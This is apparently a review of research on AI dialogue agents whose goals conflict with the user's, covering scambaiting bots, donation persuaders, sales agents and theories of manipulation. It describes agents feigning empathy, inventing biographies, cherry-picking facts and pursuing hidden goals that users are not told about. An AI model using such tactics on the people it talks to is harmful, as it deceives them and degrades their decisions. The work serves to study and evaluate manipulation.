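# Persuasion and Rapport-Building by AI Dialogue Agents Whose Goals Conflict with the User's

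## Dialogue between parties with conflicting goals, and where persuasion becomes manipulation

Most dialogue agents, which are AI systems that hold conversations with people, serve the person they talk to, but some serve somebody else. They bargain with a seller, ask a stranger for a donation, or keep fraudsters busy so they have less time for real victims. *End-to-End Trainable Non-Collaborative Dialog System* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that stalls fraudsters. The system plays an online shopper, and student volunteers played scammers who pose as Amazon customer service to get the shopper's details. In one exchange, the caller asks for a card number, and the system asks why. The caller says it is needed to track the order. The system asks why the address won't do. When the caller insists on having both, the system gives a fictitious card number and asks for the caller's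 phone number in case they lose the connection. The caller provides it. In a real scam, that phone number might be useful to an investigator.

In *non-collaborative dialogue*, the person and the AI system do not share a goal. The usual contrast is with booking a table, where someone asks for a table for four at eight and both succeed if the system finds one. Neither has a reason to mislead the other.

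Published definitions tend to add conditions to this broad definition. *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2023) describes parties with competing interests who still aim to reach an agreement, and *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues* (2023) specifies an agreement that favours the system. In *METRO*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect the user to resist. These conditions suit haggling over a second-hand bicycle but fit other cases badly. The fake shopper has no agreement to reach with the caller, although the survey lists deceiving attackers as a typical application. Someone who doesn't know that the agent advising them works for a seller will not resist it. The broad definition is better because it includes this last case. *Goal Awareness for Conversational AI* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2023) widens the term differently,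 to include users who won't cooperate, such as an angry customer who has to calm down before anyone can fix the problem. Dealing with such users takes patience more than strategy and raises fewer of the same worries.

### Small talk with a purpose

Someone booking a table will tolerate a curt agent, but someone whose interests conflict with the agent's can refuse, lie or leave, so the agent has to give them reasons to keep talking. This makes *social content* important, meaning the greetings, thanks, apologies and sympathy that do not directly advance the task. Li and colleagues call talk outside the task "off-task" and give the example of an agent collecting for a children's charity. Midway through the conversation, the user asks how the agent feels about war. If the agent responds by asking for a donation, it may well lose the user, because people are more likely to end a conversation when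 the system ignores their questions. Li and colleagues prefer a reply that condemns war and adds that a donation can help its child victims, which answers the question while also promoting the donation.

People whose goals conflict make small talk too. Li and colleagues also collected conversations between pairs of online workers. One worker played a scammer, after some training in how to draw out information, and the other played the target. In the 100 conversations that annotators labelled sentence by sentence, scammers produced 292 social sentences and targets 252, out of 3,044 sentences in all. One target, who later reported having spotted the fraud, asked where the scammer was calling from and said they wanted to praise the customer service, and the scammer gave a location.

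Talk of this kind is meant to produce *rapport*, a sense of connection and ease. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, pair rapport with trust, which they define as a willingness to depend on another party despite the risk. They list ways a language model might build both: politeness, flattery, mirroring the user's mood, claiming shared interests, agreeing with whatever the user thinks, and simulating empathy. Some of these are better supported than others. For shared interests, they draw on research about trust and rapport between humans, and only hypothesize that a model that feigns such interests would win trust faster. They leave open how far a person can see an AI system as sharing an interest at all.

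Experimental evidence suggests that rapport helps human negotiators. *Schmooze or Lose* (Morris, Nadler and colleagues, 2002) had pairs negotiate by email and gave half of them a short personal phone call first. The pairs who had chatted felt more rapport, made more trusting plans and got better economic and social outcomes. Their plans were no less ambitious, so the chat does not seem to have made them less demanding. But in those calls, each negotiator could learn something true about the other. An agent with an invented biography only imitates that exchange, and the study does not show whether rapport would still help both sides in that case.

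### What a present-day agent consists of

Nearly all current agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can hold an open-ended conversation. A developer writes a prompt that states a goal and usually a persona. At every turn, software sends the model this prompt and the conversation so far, which serves as the agent's memory. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) describes such a system for *scambaiting*, or posing as a victim to waste a scammer's time or draw out information. The system uses one prompt and a ChatGPT-based model to write replies in email threads, with a set of ready-made victim personas that differ in tone and background. A human operator reviews each suggested reply before it is sent. *Anansi* (2026), a system aimed at job scams that arrive by text message, generates a new victim persona for each scammer, including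 the demographic and financial details that scammers often ask for. Its operators step in when a reply starts to look artificial.

Some developers have the agent choose a *dialogue strategy*, the kind of move to make next, before it writes its reply. Yang and colleagues use a language model to label each move in transcripts of expert persuaders and bargainers and keep the sequences that tended to end well. During a live conversation, their agent looks up the stored situation most like the present one and gets a suggestion for its next reply and a longer plan, such as building credibility before proposing a donation.

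An agent built from a prompt has its goal written in a few lines of text. A developer can change those lines to make the agent serve someone else's interests while keeping the same warm, patient persona.

### Who knows about the conflict

In research on these agents, how much the other person knows varies with the setting. Someone bargaining with an agent knows that it is trying to get a better price and can discount what it says. Someone asked to donate knows what the request is, but may not know how the agent chooses its appeals or that it is a machine. A scammer who takes the agent for a victim is wrong about nearly everything, but is there to steal.

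The remaining relation is the worrying one. A user asks for help with a choice, but the deployer has given the agent a *hidden incentive*, a goal that nobody tells the user about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) recreates this in experiments where participants discuss a question of health, finance or public policy with a model whose instructions contain a covert goal. The user talks to the agent as if they shared a goal, while the agent negotiates for a different one.

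### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Philosophers have long disagreed about what counts as manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes forms of influence by whether the target can see them at work. *Rational persuasion* gives someone reasons they can evaluate, and *coercion* narrows a person's options until only one is rational. The target can see both. The paper defines *manipulation* as hidden influence that intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. *Deception*, the planting of false beliefs, is one way to manipulate. *Nudging* changes the setting in which people choose, and it may or may not be manipulative. Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because the labels help shoppers reflect. They suspect that placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is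 manipulative, because it works best on people who don't notice it.

An agent asking for a donation is persuading if it reports how much the charity spent last year and on what. It is deceiving if it invents a donor who will match the gift, coercing if it threatens to withhold the person's wages until they donate, and nudging if it shows a form with two dollars already filled in. It is manipulating, in Susser and colleagues' sense, if it detects loneliness in the person's messages and becomes a little warmer each time they lean towards giving, even if it says nothing false.

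A secrecy test excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) mentions nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, all of which are easy to notice. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is probably a failed attempt at a covert one, but that seems strained, since a teenager nagging for a phone isn't hiding anything. The entry also describes two other families of theory. One treats manipulation as trickery that leads the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something that matters little. The other treats it as pressure that stops short of coercion, such as a threat to sulk. Noggle's own proposal combines the two by treating both as ways of getting someone to make a mistake.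 The tricked person adopts a faulty state of mind, and the pressured person gives in against their own better judgement. Whether pressure works that way is still disputed.

El-Sayed and colleagues offer a more practical definition for judging an AI system's output. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to change what someone believes, wants or does, works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. To count as rationally persuasive, an output must provide relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Neither definition depends on what the model intends. This is an advantage over Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires intention, because philosophers disagree about whether software can have intentions. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that real conversations mix persuasion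 and manipulation. In their example, a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session.

They also distinguish *process harm*, the wrong of manipulating someone whether or not it works, from *outcome harm*, the damage that follows if it does. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm, as when sound advice on healthy eating leads someone into an eating disorder. Many accounts say process harm consists of a loss of autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, fairly objects that manipulation can leave a person's autonomy fully intact, so anyone who claims a loss must show it empirically. Until someone does, process harm is a moral judgement about the agent's methods, and counting manipulative phrases in a transcript does not show that the user lost autonomy.

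Manipulation is not necessarily always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry imagines an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. On one view, the manipulation is still wrong but the lives saved outweigh that wrong, so the interrogator ought to prefer a method that avoids manipulation if there is one. On another view, the manipulation is not wrong at all in this situation. Scambaiting raises a similar question with lower stakes. The fake shopper manipulates the caller by lying, and the defence is that the lie protects other people. This defence works only if the target is a scammer. The company behind Siadati and colleagues' data took its addresses from spam traps and other scambaiting platforms to be confident that they belonged to known scammers.

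### Sympathy that sells, and facts that mislead

Suppose an agent sells funeral insurance, and a man mentions that his wife died in the spring. The agent writes that it is so sorry and that these months must have been terribly hard. Two messages later, it writes that a policy would spare his children the same worry about money.

El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no emotions or mental states, so simulated empathy always carries some risk of deception. Still, they rank trust and rapport as a medium risk, below deception and tactics such as gaslighting, because people also listen more readily to good arguments from someone they trust. That ranking is sensible, but it doesn't settle the insurance case. Susser and colleagues' answer would depend on whether the man can see the purpose of the agent's sympathy. On a trickery account, he has a false belief if he thinks the agent cares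 about him, even if an on-screen notice has told him it is a machine.

The encyclopedia entry quotes a more helpful remark by the philosopher Alan Strudler, that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of it. By that standard, we should ask whether the man would still buy if somebody explained, before he paid, that the condolences were there to raise sales. If he would, the sympathy was just good manners, like wearing a good suit to a job interview. Otherwise, the sympathy got him to buy only because he didn't know its purpose, which Strudler would count as manipulation.

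An agent recommending an investment fund might mention its five-year return, low entry fee and industry award, all of them real, but leave out the heavy charge for withdrawing early. Every sentence would pass a fact-check. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways to tilt a choice, because it draws attention to what is shown and away from what may matter more. On a quick reading, though, the recommendation also fits their wording for rational persuasion, since the agent has supplied relevant facts. On a trickery account, misdirected attention is a faulty state of mind.

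But everyone who argues a case chooses which facts to present. Nobody expects the owner of a second-hand bicycle to start with the scratches, and the buyer knows to ask about them. The encyclopedia entry reports Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation is wrong, when it is wrong, because it breaks the terms of the relationship between the two parties. That fits this case well, since the same three true sentences are ordinary salesmanship from a declared seller but manipulation from something the user takes for an adviser. The insurance case is much the same, and in both a great deal depends on whether the person knows that the agent's goal is not theirs.

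### What the different kinds of study can show

Li and colleagues tested their system on 15 students who knew they were playing a part. Such tests can show that a trained system holds a coherent conversation, but not that a real criminal would keep talking to it, since volunteers have no money at stake.

Many researchers replace even the volunteers with simulated users, which are language models playing the person. Yang and colleagues tested eight agents with both simulated users and real people. On a donation task, all eight succeeded less often with real people. A language model with a plain prompt fell from 62% to 33%, and the best agent fell from 78% to 66%. In price bargaining, five of the eight did better against real people. Simulated users can therefore be easier or harder than real people, depending on the task and the agent, so no fixed correction will convert one kind of score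 into the other.

Unlike the other evidence here, field deployments involve real scammers who want real money, but they are poor at showing causes. In the deployment that Siadati and colleagues analysed, the prompts changed over five months and operators sometimes rewrote the replies, so it is hard to tell what produced the results. Success rates also depend on which scammers are counted. Only 1,285 of the 2,638 scammers' addresses ever answered, so a rate calculated over those 1,285 is about twice as high as one calculated over all 2,638.

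Game-theoretic models predict what scammers and decoys would do given assumed costs and pay-offs, so the predictions are only as good as those assumptions. Negotiation contests have a measurable outcome, the price, but results from contests between AI agents may not predict how people fare against one. Interviews with people who have worked in scam operations can reveal routines that outsiders don't see, but the samples are small and rely on participants' accounts of their own past.

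Controlled experiments are the best evidence on *efficacy*, meaning how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group. But researchers can't ethically do participants real harm, so the stakes stay low. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because a participant may have changed their mind for good reasons. Their control group also read one-sided material, on static cards, so the comparison measures what conversation adds to such material and doesn't isolate the effect of its one-sidedness.

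Audits and benchmarks measure *propensity*, how often a system uses manipulative tactics under given conditions. They are easy to repeat on each new model, but they involve no human participants, so they can't show whether the tactics change anyone's mind. Another language model, called an *AI judge*, often does the scoring, in which case the count also depends on what that model classifies as manipulation. Tests of safeguards cover only the attacks that the testers thought of.

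## Dialogue systems trained on recorded persuasion and scam conversations

Around 2019, prompting alone could not produce a persuasive agent, so researchers paid people to persuade or deceive one another in typed conversations, labelled the transcripts by hand and trained small language models on them. Prompted LLMs have since replaced those systems, but they still choose from the same lists of tactics, and researchers still test them on people who are playing a role.

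### Asking strangers for a donation

*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned one to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. Persuaders received tips and example sentences, while their partners knew only that the conversation would concern a charity. After at least ten turns, both privately entered how much they would give. The resulting corpus, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 conversations, and 54% of the people being persuaded gave something.

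The researchers labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence and distinguished ten strategies. Seven are appeals: a persuader can argue from evidence, stir up empathy or guilt, cite the charity's record, tell a personal story, start with a small request, promise to donate too, or explain how donating works. The other three are questions about the charity, the task and the person's own life ("Do you have kids?"). Persuaders ask these questions partly to build a relationship.

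Only one of the ten strategies, explaining how donating works, was associated with donating. Clear instructions may make giving easier, but Wang and colleagues concede that people who already meant to give may have asked how. The second explanation is at least as plausible, since persuaders chose their own strategies and could adapt them to each person.

Wang and colleagues hoped to match persuasion strategies to personalities, and they found some associations. For example, emotional appeals were associated with donating among extraverts, as were personal questions among more neurotic people. But ten strategies and 23 measured traits make 230 possible pairings, and testing them all at the usual 5% threshold would be expected to produce about a dozen significant results by chance. The researchers warn against reading much into these results.

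In the labelled conversations, 236 people agreed to donate, but 88 of them then gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. (The paper prints 43% for the first group, but 88 out of 236 is 37%.) These broken promises by real people deserve more attention because many later agents train on what a simulated person agrees to in the chat.

### A label that many people did not believe

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, used a chatbot as the persuader and recruited 790 people. The chatbot followed a fixed agenda of greeting the person, asking up to four questions, making the appeals in a set order until the person agreed to donate, and then asking for a larger donation. Some participants saw the name "Jessie" before every message, and the others saw "Jessie (bot)".

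Overall, 45% of people donated, compared with 54% in the earlier study, although the two studies did not run side by side. The label hardly changed what people believed. Of those who saw "(bot)", 36.1% thought they had talked to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only the name. The odds of donating were about one and a half times as high among people who thought Jessie was human.

People probably donate less when they think the persuader is a bot, but we can't tell from this study how much less, because researchers can't randomly assign beliefs. Someone who had a smooth, pleasant chat may have been readier both to think Jessie was human and to donate. Shi and colleagues also looked only at participants who believed the label they saw, and in that group the odds of donating were about 40% lower when the label was "(bot)". This comparison has a similar weakness, because it excludes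 people for something that happened after the random assignment.

Personal questions such as "Do you have kids?" raised donations among people who thought they were talking to a human, but not among those who thought they were talking to a bot. By Strudler's standard, this comes close to manipulation.

The chatbot copied the wording of its appeals from the PersuasionForGood transcripts, which include sentences such as "I will match your donation" and a story about a brother and birthday gifts. These statements are false when the chatbot repeats them, though the workers who first typed them may have been telling the truth. In one printed conversation, the chatbot, Jessie, says it wonders what it would do if it were raising its kids in Syria. Nobody had instructed it to invent a family, but it learned to claim one by copying people who had families.

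### How MISSA builds a reply

Li and colleagues trained their fake shopper, MISSA, on AntiScam, a corpus of 220 role-played conversations between online workers. In each, one worker played the target, Jim Lee, who had ordered a heater that never came. Jim was to behave normally until he judged the caller to be an attacker. He was then to protect his card details and try to get the caller's details or, if that failed, waste the caller's time. Both workers could earn a bonus.

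Of the 220 targets, 172 recognised the attacker. Li and colleagues take the 48 misses as a sign that the attackers were well trained. The result doesn't show how often real victims would recognise an attacker, because the targets had instructions to look out for one. Every caller was also an attacker, so a target who accused everybody would have scored 100%.

Annotators gave each sentence two labels. The first is its *intent*, which is either on-task or off-task. The on-task intents are asking for information, providing it and refusing it. Of the twelve off-task intents, half are general (such as an open question or a positive answer) and half are social (such as a greeting or an apology). The second label, the *semantic slot*, records what the sentence is about, such as a card number or a billing address. For example, "What's the best number to reach you?" has the intent of asking for information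 and the slot for a phone number. The off-task intents stay the same across tasks, so a developer has to define only the on-task intents and slots for a new task. Li and colleagues did this for the donation task.

MISSA is built on GPT, a language model from 2018 and a distant ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers trained it first on casual conversation and then on AntiScam. Training adjusts the model to reduce a weighted sum of six errors:

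*L* = 2*L*(words) + *L*(caller's intent) + *L*(caller's slot) + *L*(own intent) + *L*(own slot) + *L*(next reply)

The first term of the loss measures how badly the model predicts each next word, and it has double weight. The next four measure how badly the model labels the caller's sentences and its own. The last measures how badly it distinguishes the actual next reply from randomly chosen ones. All six terms reward imitating the people in the corpus, and none rewards keeping a scammer talking or penalises giving away information.

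The turn in which MISSA gives in and hands over the card number shows how the parts fit together.

1. The model takes in Jim's invented details, the recent conversation and the caller's new sentence, and it predicts an intent and a slot for that sentence.
2. It produces a marker for the intent of its own first sentence and then writes a sentence to fit. For "Alright, it is", followed by the number, that marker would be the one for providing information.
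3. It produces a second marker, this time for asking, and a second sentence that requests the caller's phone number in case the line drops.
4. It repeats the process with some randomness in the choice of words, which yields several different candidate replies.
5. A filter made of a few hand-written rules throws out unreasonable candidates, such as one that asks for a phone number the caller has already supplied.
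6. The software swaps a placeholder in the chosen reply for the card number in Jim's profile.

The baseline system gave away the card number at the first request, and MISSA did so after withholding it for two turns. This is odd behaviour for a system meant to resist scammers, even though the card was fictitious. The model learned it from the workers who played Jim, who were supposed to act normally at first and sometimes gave out their details. Another filter rule could have blocked the reply.

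### The filter did most of the work

The 15 students who tested MISSA played the attacker against five versions of the system, at least three times each, for 225 conversations in total. The table leaves out one version, a hybrid that did slightly worse than the baseline. The third column shows the average number of kinds of information the system got from the attacker, out of three (name, address and phone number).

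| Version | Turns | Kinds of information | Engagement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without intents or slots | 8.5 | 1.025 | 2.68 |
| MISSA | 14.9 | 1.294 | 3.69 |
| MISSA without intent markers | 14.8 | 1.341 | 3.78 |
| MISSA without the filter | 9.9 | 1.000 | 2.87 |

MISSA kept the students talking much longer than the baseline did and got roughly one extra piece of information in every four conversations. Without the filter, most of that gain disappeared. Without the intent markers, the system did slightly better on engagement and information, though its sentences were less fluent. With 45 conversations per version, differences that small are probably noise, and they don't show that the markers helped it get information.

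A separate test on held-out AntiScam conversations supports this. MISSA's replies had the same intent as the human target's reply 35.1% of the time, against 34.8% for the baseline. The labels improved the wording of the replies but had little effect on their intent. The filter also uses the labels to decide which candidate replies to reject, but the largest improvement came from a few handwritten rules.

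### Puppeteer keeps a script in charge

MISSA was trained on conversations from one scam. In *Puppeteer*, Charnsethikul, Crotty and colleagues argue that a model trained this way brings details of that scam into conversations about others, and that an LLM with no special training now writes better replies. However, an LLM acting as a scambaiter can lose track of the information it is supposed to get, or ask for it so persistently that it gives itself away.

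Their remedy goes back to a design for email that *Agenda Pushing in Email to Thwart Phishing* (Cho, Bartlett and Freedman, 2021) presented without test results. Suppose a scammer asks whether the recipient is interested in a job and proposes a meeting. A script can respond by asking where the sender is based, which ignores the question. A small language model, trained on the "yes, and" principle of improvised theatre, can reply that it has been looking for a job, but this does not advance the defender's goal. The original Puppeteer put both kinds of sentence in one email.

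The later version uses ChatGPT to read and to write, with a script in between. At each turn, ChatGPT estimates how likely it is that the scammer is asking for something, offering help, raising a problem, refusing or just talking. The script keeps a running probability for each of these five kinds of pushback, *s*, and updates it like this:

new(*s*) ∝ (1 − *m*) × old(*s*) + *m* × estimate(*s*)

Here *m* is the largest of the current estimates, and ∝ means that the script rescales the five results to add up to one. The clearer the message, therefore, the more it outweighs the history. In the paper's example, Puppeteer has asked for a phone number and the scammer asks for the victim's number instead. ChatGPT assigns a probability of 0.88 to "asking", and the running probability of that state rises from 0.19 to 0.67. The script then adds an instruction that suits the state, such as to look for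 an alternative, to the prompt for the next reply.

The script has the system alternate between drawing out information and making small talk. The system makes no more than two requests in a row unless the scammer starts to reveal something, in which case it keeps asking. After twelve turns without progress, it offers one of the victim's invented details in the hope of getting something in return. If that also fails, it only chats, to use up the scammer's time. One of the small-talk instructions is to include a few typos.

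Charnsethikul and colleagues recruited people online to play scammers and didn't tell them that the victim was a bot. In each of two scenarios, 22 people talked to Puppeteer and 22 to ChatGPT with a fixed prompt. Puppeteer got at least part of an address from 15 of the 22 (68%) in both scenarios. ChatGPT did so with 12 (55%) when the scammers posed as Amazon staff and with 8 (36%) when they offered a fictitious gift card. More people also took Puppeteer for a human, 16 compared with 12 for ChatGPT in the Amazon scenario and 14 compared with 8 in the gift card scenario.

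The paper reports that Puppeteer did best on every measure, but in the Amazon scenario it got 8 phone numbers and the fixed prompt got 9. Only about half of the addresses were complete. The groups were too small for statistical tests, and in the Amazon scenario the lead on addresses was only three people. The script probably helps, especially when the LLM has no background knowledge of the supposed company, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

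### What volunteers playing scammers leave out

Charnsethikul and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers may not behave like their volunteers. Their instructions made the agent's job easier by asking participants to stick to an assigned profile and not make up information about themselves, so participants risked nothing by telling the truth. Some gave false addresses anyway. A criminal has a strong reason to lie, and we can't tell from the test how often one would.

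MISSA's evaluation also doesn't test suspicion. The students had to use similar sentences with all five versions and rate each one, so they knew they were talking to software. Their engagement scores reflect which version they preferred talking to, and can't show whether a scammer would become suspicious or try the card number and find that it doesn't work.

Volunteers also don't choose whether to engage. A scammer who stays for 15 turns gives up time with other potential victims, while a student who does so is completing an assignment. Real scammers can also ignore the bait from the start, as many did in the deployment that Siadati and colleagues analysed. Role-play is still a reasonable way to compare two versions of a system under the same conditions, but it can't show how often either version would succeed with real scammers.

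### Questioning the possible victim

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *IFDDS*, describe a telephone robot that the Chinese payment company Ant Group put into service to protect customers from fraud. When Ant's fraud detection blocks a payment, the robot calls the customer and asks about it. The customer usually wants the payment to go through and the robot may have to talk them out of it, but the conflict of goals is milder here because the robot is acting for the customer's own good.

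The robot learned from recordings of human agents who had made such calls. One model imitates how the agents chose what to say next. A second, trained on the fraud types agents noted after each call, estimates the risk after every answer. A third picks the best scripted line. If the robot finds no risk, it lifts the block. In a sample dialogue, the customer has tried to pay 3,000 yuan for a three-dimensional model. The robot asks whether he is doing part-time or rebate tasks. He says yes, and the estimated probability of a known part-time job scam reaches 0.99. The robot then tells him to stop making such payments and says goodbye.

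In live use, calls averaged more than eight turns, over 94% of users were satisfied, and wrongly blocked payments fell by nearly 80%. That drop is impressive, but a robot that unblocked every payment would cut wrongly blocked payments by 100%. The paper doesn't report how many real victims' payments the robot let through, or how many people stopped paying after it warned them. IFDDS shows that a company can run such conversations at scale without annoying its customers, but not that they prevent fraud.

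### Separating the choice of move from the wording

The donation task remained popular. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024), a survey, describes a system trained by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a program through trial and error to increase a reward. The reward had separate parts for persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and avoiding repetition. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) presents a chatbot that combines facts with social replies, on the reasoning that a persuader should acknowledge what people say as well as advance the request.

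LLMs later made it easy to produce a decent sentence for any of the ten strategies, but they are less reliable at choosing between them. Researchers therefore added a *strategy planner*, a small model that reads the conversation and picks the next move from a fixed list. The LLM then follows a written instruction for that move. Only the planner needs training. Yang and colleagues point out that experts create such lists by manually analyzing transcripts, including PersuasionForGood for persuasion and a corpus of haggling for negotiation.

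A planner called PPDPP learned by practising against an LLM that played the user. In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) suspected that practice against a single simulated user would make a planner rigid, so they built 300 simulated users with different personalities and ways of resisting. PPDPP got a donation from 53% of those with a "behavioral" decision-making style but from 12% of those with a "directive" one. An LLM with a plain prompt did slightly better with the directive users.

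Before each move, their own planner, TRIP, uses an LLM to infer from the conversation what the user wants and is likely to do next, and takes this into account when choosing the move. It also trains against 40 varied simulated users instead of one. On the donation task, it earns 1 point if the user agrees, loses 1 if the conversation fails, and loses 0.1 for every turn. The reward doesn't penalize false statements. The per-turn penalty also makes it unsuitable for a scambaiter, which should earn points for prolonging the conversation.

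It is doubtful that the simulated personalities resemble real ones. In PersuasionForGood, more agreeable people were more likely to donate, but PPDPP succeeded with only 18% of agreeable simulated users, compared with 47% of those assigned "openness". The comparison is rough because the persuaders were different, but a planner that tailors its approach to agreeable simulated users may be learning something that isn't true of real agreeable people.

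### Opponents that learn too

TRIP's simulated users vary, but they don't get better at resisting as the planner gets better at persuading. *Battling against Tough Resister* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAIA, a method that gives the resister a planner too. GAIA first trains both planners on labelled human dialogues, saving resisters of varying strength from this stage. It then has the persuader and resisters play against each other. When the persuader earns a reward *R*, the resister gets −*R*, so each side improves at the other's expense.

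Training ends at an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither side has much to gain by changing alone. If *V* is the persuader's expected reward, π\* and μ\* are the final strategies of persuader and resister, and ε is a small tolerance, the condition is

*V*(π, μ\*) − ε ≤ *V*(π\*, μ\*) ≤ *V*(π\*, μ) + ε

for every alternative π and μ. The left half says that no other persuader would do better by more than ε against this resister. The right half says that no other resister could hold this persuader down by more than ε. In practice, the program trains one side further while the other stands still, checks how much it gains, and stops when neither gains more than ε.

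On the donation task, an LLM with a plain prompt succeeded in 10.5% of conversations, PPDPP in 46.3%, TRIP in 52.8% and GAIA in 56.2%. Most of the improvement came from having a planner. In a different task, persuading people who post hate speech to change their attitude, GAIA led the other planners by about five points against tough resisters and about three against weak ones, as expected from its training. But LLMs played the users in these tests. In the paper's human evaluation, people judged transcripts of bargaining, and no person was the target of the persuasion. In the 300-user test by Zhang and colleagues, PPDPP had succeeded on the same donation task only 32% of the time, which shows how much such scores depend on who plays the user.

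*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence by training a small model to divide books, hats and balls by bargaining with one fixed partner. The model learned that partner's habits more than it learned general bargaining skills. It reached agreement in 86.5% of games with its training partner, but in only 43.1% and 52.3% of games with two unfamiliar LLMs, and in 17.9% of games with a copy of itself.

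Their alternative trains the sales model and the customer model together but rewards them separately. They applied it to telephone sales for a unit of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, where the agent tries to get a customer's permission for further contact on the messaging service WeChat. Both models first learned from about 50,000 recordings of real sales calls. Further training then rewarded the sales model mainly for results and the customer model for behaving realistically. This avoids GAIA's assumption that one side's gain is always the other's loss, which fits sales calls badly because the customer may want a car and so gain from the call too.

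With simulated customers that neither side had encountered in training, the larger of two jointly trained sales models scored 89.6% on the most lenient measure of success and 23.8% on the strictest. The best model trained against a fixed partner scored 84.6% and 19.6%. For the smaller model, joint training raised success from 37.2% to 53.4%, but the rate of *hallucination*, meaning made-up statements, rose from 9.7% to 28.6%. The larger model showed no such increase. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose LLM given only a prompt, scored 85.4% on the lenient measure, so the recordings and joint training gave the larger model an advantage of only about four points.

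## Field deployments of AI agents that keep scammers talking

Automated scambaiting is older than LLMs. A bot called Lenny stalled phone scammers with recorded clips, and Re:scam, from the online safety group Netsafe, answered scam emails from fixed templates. Neither could adapt much to what a scammer said, as LLMs can. In late 2024, the British phone company O2 unveiled Daisy, an LLM-based voice agent that plays a grandmother. *A phone company developed an AI 'granny' to beat scammers* (Wise, 2024) describes Daisy chatting about a kitten called Fluffy while failing to follow the caller's instructions.

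Several organisations have since deployed such agents against real scammers. Operators usually report how much time the scammers lost or how many of their bank accounts the agents uncovered. It is much harder to determine whether the agents prevented anyone from losing money.

### Five months of email

Siadati and colleagues analysed an email system built to find *mule accounts*, bank accounts, often in another person's name, through which scammers receive and move stolen money. Blocking a scam email barely hinders the sender, but losing an account interrupts the flow of money. Over 154 days, the system wrote to 2,638 scammers' addresses as ten invented victims, and the two sides exchanged 18,797 messages. Human operators reviewed every message. For 120 days they sent the model's text unchanged, and for the other 34 they could edit it.

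The paper proposes several measures for such systems, of which four matter most here:

- The *takeoff ratio* is the share of contacted scammers who reply at all. It was 48.7%.
- The *information disclosure rate* is the share of conversations in which the scammer reveals usable details, in this case a mule account.
- *Information disclosure speed* is the average number of messages or days before that happens, counting only the conversations where it does.
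- The *human acceptance rate* is the share of the model's suggested replies that operators send without changes.

The abstract's disclosure rate of about 32% counts only the scammers who replied. Of all 2,638 addresses, 466 (17.7%) led to a mule account, which is a better estimate of what a similar system would achieve. About half of the addresses that didn't reply had already stopped working when the system wrote to them, so writing sooner might raise the rate.

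The 32% also doesn't fit the paper's other numbers. If 1,285 scammers replied, 466 disclosures would be 36%. The printed figure, 31.74%, is 466 out of 1,468, the number left after subtracting the 1,170 silent addresses the paper mentions elsewhere. This looks like a clerical error, but it affects the comparison between the model and the human editors.

### Human editing made little difference

The table compares the two periods. The numbers of accounts are calculated from the paper's percentages, and the shares of repliers are all based on the count of 1,285.

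| | Model's text unchanged | Human editing allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses contacted | 1,865 | 773 |
| Scammers who replied | 891 | 394 |
| Mule accounts disclosed | 332 | 134 |
| Disclosures as a share of all addresses | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| Disclosures as a share of repliers | 37.3% | 34.0% |
| Average messages to disclosure | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| Average days to disclosure | 8.9 | 3.8 |

Siadati and colleagues conclude that human oversight gives a small benefit once a scammer has replied. They report 30.9% for the model alone and 34.0% with human editing, but the 30.9% uses the larger count of repliers. When repliers are counted the same way in both periods, the model alone does slightly better, by a margin small enough to be chance. These results are not good evidence that editing uncovered more accounts.

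The typical scammer gave up an account at about the same speed with or without editing. The median time, which a few very slow cases hardly affect, was 3.2 days with editing and 3.3 days overall. Editing does seem to have made disclosures faster, but the 34-day editing period was too short to include any that took two months, and the slowest in the data took over 120 days.

It is also unclear how much people edited the model's suggestions. The paper reports a human acceptance rate of 69%, but its breakdown by edit size shows that only about 42% of suggestions were left unchanged. Many of the edits were five characters or fewer. A company deciding how many people to hire can probably expect a model to do most of the writing, but the deployment doesn't show that it can work unsupervised, because a person read every message in both periods.

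### When scammers talk and when they go quiet

Half of the account disclosures came within 3.3 days of first contact, and 90% within 18.9 days. The median disclosure took eight messages. Scammers who disclosed an account replied faster, after a median of 2.4 hours, compared with 6.9 hours for the others. An operator could use reply speed to decide which conversations deserve attention.

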